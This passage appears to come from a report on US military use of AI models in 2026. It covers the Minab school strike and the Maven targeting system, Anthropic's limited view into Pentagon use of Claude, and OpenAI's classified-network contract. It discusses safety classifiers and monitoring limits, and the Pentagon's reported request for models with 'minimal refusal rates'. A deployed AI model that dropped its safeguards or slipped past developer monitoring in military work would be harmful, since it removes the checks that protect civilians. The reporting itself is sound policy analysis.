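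These failures could have led to the strike without any AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and outdated information. The former senior defence official who spoke to the Post also warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades.

A Bloomberg investigation published in September, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributed a larger role to software. These people said Maven included the site in its recommended targets for the first day because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations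 too much, and that the system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not reviewed the site.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds from the same investigation that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The partisan newsletter's headline overstates the findings, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion and the investigators described reliance on AI as one of three failures, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

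CNN's sources said that alerts existed and officials ignored them, while Bloomberg's said that staff had counted on a warning that never came. Both accounts could be right if the alerts were in a different program or were too general to point to Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

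No published evidence links the output of Claude or any other language model to the strike. Bloomberg's sources connected Maven to it, but Maven contains much besides Claude, and ordinary software can put an old database entry on a target list. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

Claude might still have summarised the file on the site or helped to rank the site. If the file contained only the outdated label, an accurate summary would have repeated the mistake. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models had caused the error. The investigators should be able to obtain Maven's records, but outsiders would need their report to rule out a role for Claude.

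### Congress and the unpublished inquiry

On 12 March, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Forty-six Senate Democrats had already sent a similar request about the strike.

In a letter of 6 July, Democratic senator Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the results. She wrote that the department had still given Congress no meaningful details of how it planned to use these tools or what safeguards it had. A week later, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the probe into the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

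Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning fits Bloomberg's account of staff who trusted Maven too much, but it concerns how people work with such systems and can't establish what caused this strike.

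The Pentagon began its formal investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date. Retired general David Petraeus said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

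### What Anthropic could know

Anthropic knew that Claude was part of Maven and that the Pentagon used it for intelligence work. It could not say that it had no partnership with the Pentagon, as OpenAI could of the Israeli military, and it had little reason to be surprised that its model was in use when the war began.

It is less clear what Anthropic knew about particular strikes, because it could not read the Pentagon's prompts. In the lawsuit it filed on 9 March, its lawyers wrote that the department had "reportedly" attacked Iran with the help of the company's tools, and cited press reports. Someone at Anthropic may still have known more, because the lawyers would have relied on public sources anyway to avoid disclosing classified information. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post that week.

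In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the Minab strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played in it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Amodei could say both things because the ban on lethal autonomous warfare concerns only who decides to attack. He did not need to know what Claude had written, only that a person had approved the target, and for that he presumably relied on the military's description of its procedures. His answer also shows how little the policy covers, since it would permit an attack in which a hurried officer accepted a mistaken recommendation.

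Anthropic could have asked Palantir, whose staff were much better placed to find out. But the Pentagon had already held one such question, about the Venezuela raid, against Anthropic. Asking about a strike that had killed more than a hundred children would have given officials another question to hold against it while it was suing them. Anthropic is not reported to have asked, and Amodei's answer in June suggests that he had not learned much if it did.

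### How far the phase-out got

The Pentagon kept using Claude after Trump's order because it had no replacement ready. CBS News sources confirmed the continued use, according to Ticong (2026) in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Despite that headline, the use did not breach the order, which allowed for a transition. Engineers had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system.

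On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel, Arlon Smith, said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, citing the department's recent guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Less than a week later the California court temporarily blocked Trump's order, but this did not stop the Pentagon from changing suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight other companies to put their technology on classified networks.

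The original six months ended on 27 August with the work unfinished. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Maven had made the change "months" earlier, Palantir probably removed Claude from it between late April and July, since Stanley had said in mid-March that the transition would take more than a month to begin.

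Michael's remarks are good evidence that Claude was no longer part of Maven by September, but not that the Pentagon completed the phase-out, because he was only forecasting the last tenth of it. He also had reason to present the change as a success, and said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Anthropic's. The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon on 25 September removed one possible reason to stop the phase-out.

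One US official with access to the Pentagon's own AI platform told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home, where they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether they used it for government work. If they did, Anthropic could have found those prompts on its own servers, although it might not have recognised the customer as a government official.

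## 2025 and 2026: what the companies wrote into their military contracts

Before mid-2025 the Pentagon got OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mainly through other companies, so the developers' limits on military use depended on their contracts with Microsoft and Palantir. From June 2025 the developers also dealt with the Pentagon directly, so they could write limits into their own agreements and ask for ways to check that they were followed.

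By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. The companies also gained briefings and joint exercises, and OpenAI gained the right to place engineers with military commands. OpenAI says it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models on classified networks, but the government has blacked out the contract section most likely to show how.

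### The agreements of 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot programme worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The company gave health care for service members and their families, procurement data and cyber defence as examples, and wrote that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice of the award, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces, also mentioned warfighting.

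In July the office announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is a poor measure of spending. HigherGov values OpenAI's agreement at just under $2 million, about one per cent of the maximum, and lists it as now running until June 2027.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards were Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the government does not have to list such agreements in its public spending database. The Intercept had to sue to get them, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' agreements and described them in September 2026.

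According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics to intelligence and warfighting.

### Briefings, exercises and forecasts

Under all four agreements, the companies could receive test data, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its "operational missions and threats". They would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed, how customers were using them or might soon use them, and where the technology was heading. Some of these meetings would be classified. Google would also report on how adversaries of the United States used AI, and hold seminars on using it responsibly.

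Engineers and policy specialists from each company would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation. The companies would also forecast risks from their next models. The Pentagon hoped this cooperation would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

These provisions gave developers information they had lacked when they sold only through an intermediary. After hearing about a command's mission and rehearsing with its officers, a company could hardly claim not to know what the military wanted from its models. But briefings and exercises mostly concern plans, and they do not record what an officer later typed. The Pentagon also kept control of the exchange, since the companies were eligible only for "appropriate" briefings. The Intercept's article does not say how many briefings took place.

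The exchange is consistent with Anthropic's sworn statement that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude reached the Maven targeting system through Palantir, so the Pentagon had no obvious reason to discuss Maven with Anthropic under this separate agreement. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies said they had placed on military use. She said Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase could also cover unarmed vehicles or software agents, so the contracts do not show that either company crossed its own line, but they do show how closely both had agreed to work with the military while still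 arguing about limits.

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety specialist who had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, objected to the risk forecasts because she saw a conflict of interest in letting companies judge the dangers of their own products. A developer that cannot read military prompts has little evidence of failures in the field, though developers know their models better than most outsiders.

The Pentagon later added more deliverables, the items a contractor must supply, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The papers therefore contain more detail about the original plans than about what the companies were eventually asked to build.

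### The order to allow any lawful use

In September 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that extended the demand to every supplier (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

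Hegseth also wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. A 30-day deadline leaves a developer little time to adapt its safeguards to military work.

The new wording affects what developers learn about how the military uses their models, as well as which uses are allowed. A developer with its own list of forbidden uses has a reason to ask whether the customer is following it. Under "any lawful use" the developer could complain only that a use was illegal, and the Pentagon's lawyers would normally have judged its legality already, with information the company lacks.

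Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had accepted the contract wording for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and had removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted the wording in February 2026, after months of deliberation about how its employees would react. It supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the usual guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests. In June 2025 OpenAI had required military uses to follow its policies, but on GenAI.mil it relied on the model's refusals to block uses that the contract allowed.

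Albergotti thought it reasonable to leave the decision to the military, because officers, not AI companies, will have to answer for an operation. He also doubted that any contract could guarantee that such general-purpose software wouldn't be misused. That doubt is as much a reason for better checks as for fewer rules.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In an updated contract numbered P00003, one of the released papers, the Pentagon listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would supply. The contract defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day.

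OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not include it. Both sides therefore accept that the Pentagon asked for such models, but they dispute whether OpenAI agreed.

The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had signed a newer version on 27 February, so his statement could be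 true even if P00003 had contained the phrase.

Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and Evans's denial was unqualified. The signed paper of 6 February and the lawyer's first answer are evidence against that denial. The signed text of P00003 would settle the matter. The 27 February contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean few safeguards or none. It could also have a milder meaning, since a model for military analysts has to discuss weapons and casualties without refusing. Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to work better with classified material for similar reasons. The document did not describe the requests the model should accept, so it is unknown how much the Pentagon wanted to relax the safeguards.

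Trained refusals are a weak substitute for a developer being able to see how its models are used. Vals AI, an AI testing company, reports in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) that all frontier models have insufficient safeguards against use in autonomous warfare.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and published parts of it the next day. On 2 March it announced additional wording on surveillance. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the hasty deal a mistake and said it had made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*.

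OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud. It does not supply them for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safety software around the models, and can run and update classifiers there. It says this design lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines.

If that is right, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic, which cannot even read the risk scores that the monitor on Claude Gov records. How much more is unclear, because OpenAI has not said whether its classifiers block a request or only record it, whether their results ever leave the classified network, or whether anyone at the company may read a flagged prompt. The published text also does not name the company that runs the servers.

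OpenAI's announcement says cleared engineers will work with the government and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it doesn't explain what that phrase means. Under the contract of 27 February, the engineers can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help staff install and use the system. An engineer who helps an officer with a query will presumably see some of that query, but only a fraction of the command's work. Secrecy rules would also limit what the engineer could tell colleagues in San Francisco, as they would for cleared staff at Anthropic.

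The contract also has a section headed "System Oversight", which may contain the answers, but the government blacked out all of it. The papers The Intercept received on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may have one.

OpenAI made its claims before it had any experience with classified use. In early March, Metz reported that the military was not yet using models from OpenAI, Google or xAI on classified systems.

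### What the published clauses exclude

OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. The restrictions in the contract wording it published are narrower. The wording begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, and most of the exceptions refer to existing law or policy.

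The system may not "independently direct" weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Warren, the Democratic senator who questioned Hegseth about AI in July, noted that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. If a commander can satisfy the directive by approving a drone's mission before takeoff, the contract might permit the drone to pick its own target later.

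OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the cloud-only rule prevents. The rule makes such weapons harder to use, especially where an enemy jams radio links. But it doesn't fully prevent them, because a drone with a working connection could send images to a data centre and act on the reply.

OpenAI also says that the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing weapons before deployment cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. The difference may soon matter, because President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June.

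The original clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for argument about data the Pentagon buys from commercial brokers. The amendment of 2 March forbids deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. It does not cover incidental surveillance, in which an agency gathers information on Americans without targeting them. Warren asked whether the Pentagon's agreements allow this.

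OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, may not use its services without a new agreement. It said the department had "affirmed" this but quoted no clause. But the contract has rules for "intelligence activities", so both sides evidently expected other parts of the department to use the models for intelligence.

### What OpenAI could check

A military analyst might give the model a file with the movements of 40,000 phones and ask which of them were near a certain building on two dates. A classifier could detect a request to track people, but not whether the phones belonged to Americans, whether a broker had sold the data or whether the analyst had a lawful purpose. To find out, a reviewer with a security clearance would have to ask the analyst or a Pentagon lawyer.

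The same difficulty affects most of OpenAI's promises. The table assumes that its safety software works as the company describes.

| Promise | Published terms | What OpenAI could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays in the cloud | No deployment on edge devices | Probably fully, since OpenAI decides where to supply its models |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay on | OpenAI runs and updates them | Largely, while it keeps access to the safety software |
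| No domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Requests that look like tracking, but often not whose data they involve or why |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | Requests for targets, but not what another program does with the answer |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Requests to score or rank people, but not whether an official reviews the result |
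| No use by the NSA and similar agencies | A new agreement needed | Which offices have accounts, if the Pentagon or the cloud company shares that information |

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

The Intercept objected in March that OpenAI and the government were withholding the only real proof, the contract. A company spokesperson answered its questions with links to Altman's earlier statements. OpenAI has since published no more of the text, and the February contract emerged in the lawsuit with its most relevant section blacked out. Some secrecy is normal in a contract for classified networks, but it is hard to see why the Pentagon could not disclose whether OpenAI's staff may read flagged prompts, since that would reveal nothing about an operation.

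Critics also argued that a promise tied to the law adds little to it. Warren wrote that any standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to civilian harm and violations of civil liberties. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, said in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. She said this "regulation by contract" may be poorly suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

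OpenAI's main reply is that it relies on the contract, cloud deployment, its safety software, its cleared staff and existing US law together, so no single safeguard has to be enough. It says the Pentagon told it that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the department had no plans for it. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it does not expect that to happen. In September Evans repeated the three red lines to The Intercept and said they were in the signed agreement, but he did not mention the legal qualifications in the published clauses.

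OpenAI also says its contract has better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. Anthropic's two prohibitions did not depend on what the law allowed, but the company could not check whether they were followed. OpenAI accepted a looser rule and says it can watch for breaches. Its argument is convincing only if the safety software reports to someone at OpenAI who can act, and the public has no evidence of that beyond OpenAI's own statements.

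OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon did so anyway, then signed up other suppliers.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from other companies on its classified networks. Warren's letter lists eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not released a model when she wrote. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists seven, without Oracle.

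The Pentagon disclosed very little about the terms. It said the companies' technology would run on classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7) for "lawful operational use". Its stated purposes included combining data and supporting decisions in combat. It cited the volume of use on GenAI.mil as evidence of success. More than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts there in five months.

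Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts by 20 July. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. She also asked what safeguards the companies had on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether Google or SpaceX has anything like the oversight OpenAI claims.

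Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are intermediaries, so a developer could again find that the military is using its model under another company's terms. Nothing published shows whether the safeguards in OpenAI's February agreement would apply if a Pentagon office got the same models from Microsoft.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a directive on AI in national security that could conflict with OpenAI's promises. The directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on. It also bars companies from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

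OpenAI had said in February that it would run and update its own classifiers on the Pentagon's system. Because a classifier that blocks prompts can prevent some uses, updating it might count as a material change. If agencies apply the memorandum strictly, the Pentagon would have to approve those updates. A classifier that only records activity would raise fewer problems, but OpenAI could then do little to stop a breach as it happened. Microsoft disabled part of the Israeli military's cloud service in 2025 without needing the customer's consent.

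Agencies must also end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a rule against AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and largely a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, likewise thinks officials want to prevent similar disputes. The memorandum does not explicitly mention usage policies, so agencies have some freedom to decide which limits to punish.

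Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. He also ordered a classified annex in the same period, so some of the rules that now govern these contracts may never be public.
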